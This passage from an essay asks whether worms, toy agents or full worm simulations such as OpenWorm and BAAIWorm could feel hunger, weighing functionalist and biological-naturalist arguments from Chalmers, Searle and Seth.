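Some indicators are easy to build, which is a problem for the theories behind them. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, discusses the "small network argument" that a handful of connected units can often carry out the mechanism a theory identifies with consciousness. For example, a toy agent could have a feedback loop or a tiny "workspace" that broadcasts one signal to several parts. Supporters of the theory must then accept that the agent is conscious, add a requirement such as a minimum size, or say that the theory covers only brains like ours.

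Albantakis thinks building toy systems still helps, because it forces theorists to say exactly what they mean. But it can't show which theory is right, since scientists can check a theory only against people who report their experiences. The worm makes this problem more acute, because a simple learning program may have clearer agency than a worm and could score higher on this method.

### Simulating the worm itself

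A full simulation of the worm would be a much stronger case than a toy agent, because it would copy the whole animal instead of a few signs of hunger. The OpenWorm project, which aims to build such a simulation, began in 2010, according to Asterisk's *We can, must, and will simulate nematode brains*. It is still far from simulating a worm that could be hungry.

The OpenWorm roadmap (February 2026) describes a working simulation with 302 identical neurons, 95 muscles and a soft body made of about 100,000 particles. The neurons drive the muscles, but the body does not affect the neurons. A standard run simulates 15 milliseconds. A real worm crawling at 0.1 millimetres a second would move about 0.0015 millimetres in that time, and the three-hour fast that makes worms most likely to cross copper lasts 720,000 times as long as the run.

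OpenWorm's plans also leave hunger until much later. The project intends to give the neurons their different types, then add touch and 31,479 interactions between peptides and their receptors, and later the gut. But the planned gut model covers the 50-second rhythm that controls defecation. Peptide signals from the gut, which carry much of the worm's hunger to its neurons, belong to a later phase that has no detailed plan or date. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* lists steering by chemicals, steering by temperature and learning as future goals for the project.

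Other models simulate both brain and body, with each affecting the other. *The embodied brain* (2026) describes BAAIWorm, a 2024 model that links a nervous system based on the wiring map to a body and an environment. Its makers adjusted its connection strengths to match recordings of brain activity in real worms. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive source as real worms do. The review also covers simZFish, a simulated zebrafish larva whose makers then built a robot fish to check their results, and a fruit fly simulation used to infer from filmed movements which leg muscles work together.

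None of these models needs a hunger state to do what its makers built it for. But progress may be quick. In May 2026, the Allen Institute's *How far are we from human brain simulation* suggested that scientists could re-create the brain function of a small animal within several years.

How much a simulation must include to be complete is uncertain. The wiring map leaves out peptides, for example. Weir points out that 302 neurons make a simple system only if processes inside each cell don't matter much. A simulation could reproduce the worm's crawling perfectly and still leave out whatever makes the worm hungry.

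### Whether the pattern is enough

Computational functionalists think that if real worms feel hunger, a simulation of a whole worm, including the gut, would feel it too, because it would process information in the same way.

Their best argument comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, who asks us to suppose that surgeons replace a person's neurons, one at a time, with chips that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. The person would still behave normally and say "I'm hungry" at lunchtime. If the feeling faded along the way, the person would be badly wrong about their own experience while reasoning as well as ever, which seems hard to believe. The argument is weaker for worms, because a worm makes no claims about its experience and so would not be wrong about anything if the feeling faded.

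Anaesthesia also suggests that feeling depends on the pattern of brain activity. An anaesthetised patient's brain cells are still alive, but the coordination between them has changed and the patient feels nothing. This doesn't show that the pattern would be enough without living cells.

Biological naturalists think that consciousness requires something living. In a related argument, John Searle pointed out in 1980 that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet, so we shouldn't assume that a simulation of a mind has one. Functionalists answer that simulating some things does reproduce them, since a simulated calculator really adds. The two sides disagree about whether hunger is one of those things.

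The neuroscientist Anil Seth has the most developed argument that simulating hunger does not produce the feeling, just as simulating rain makes nothing wet. He ties feelings to the way a living body keeps itself alive. A hungry worm must find food or its cells will break down, and those cells constantly rebuild the machinery it uses to sense and search for food. In the toy agent, *h* can stay at 1 forever without damaging the computer. Even if the program deletes the agent when it starves, the deletion is only another step in the program and leaves the computer unharmed.

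This argument explains why hunger matters to a worm better than it explains why hunger should feel like anything. Bacteria and plants maintain themselves too, and most scientists doubt that they feel. The animals we are confident can feel are alive, but they also have brains that process information in similar ways, so we can't tell from them whether feeling requires life or that kind of processing.

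The two sides disagree less about robots. According to Solms and colleagues, Seth accepts that a robot could have real needs for energy and repair, which would make it "artificially alive", though it would not continually produce its own parts as a cell does. On his view, a robot that had to find its own electricity would therefore be a better candidate for awareness than a simulated worm, even if its processing were much cruder.

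Functionalism has its own difficulty. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a later paper with the same main title as Butlin and colleagues' report, sets out several kinds of objection, including one about recordings. If researchers recorded every neuron in a worm as it crossed a copper strip, then played the recording back through an artificial copy of its nervous system, the copy would go through the same states in the same order. But it would not be computing anything, because it would go through those states even if the copper were twice as strong. So a functionalist should say that the worm might feel something and the copy would not, although the same activity took place in both. It is strange that a feeling should depend on what would have happened in other circumstances. Functionalists can accept this, since whether something is a working thermostat also depends on what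 it would do at other temperatures.

Under integrated information theory, where experience depends on physical wiring, the same simulated worm could have more experience on one chip than on another. Such comparisons are becoming practical. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) describes running a model of the worm on Loihi 2, an Intel chip whose circuits exchange signals somewhat as neurons do. Supporters of the theory would have to examine the chip's circuits before judging whether the simulated worm feels hungry, even if it behaved identically on a laptop.

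If the only reason to think a simulation feels hunger is that it copies the worm, it can't be more likely to feel hunger than the worm is. Someone might think there is a 5 per cent chance that the worm feels hunger, and a 50 per cent chance that the right pattern of processing is enough for feeling. If the two questions are independent, that person should give a complete simulation about a 2.5 per cent chance of feeling hunger. The questions may not be independent, because people who think that only processing matters often set a high standard for it, and the worm may not meet that standard.
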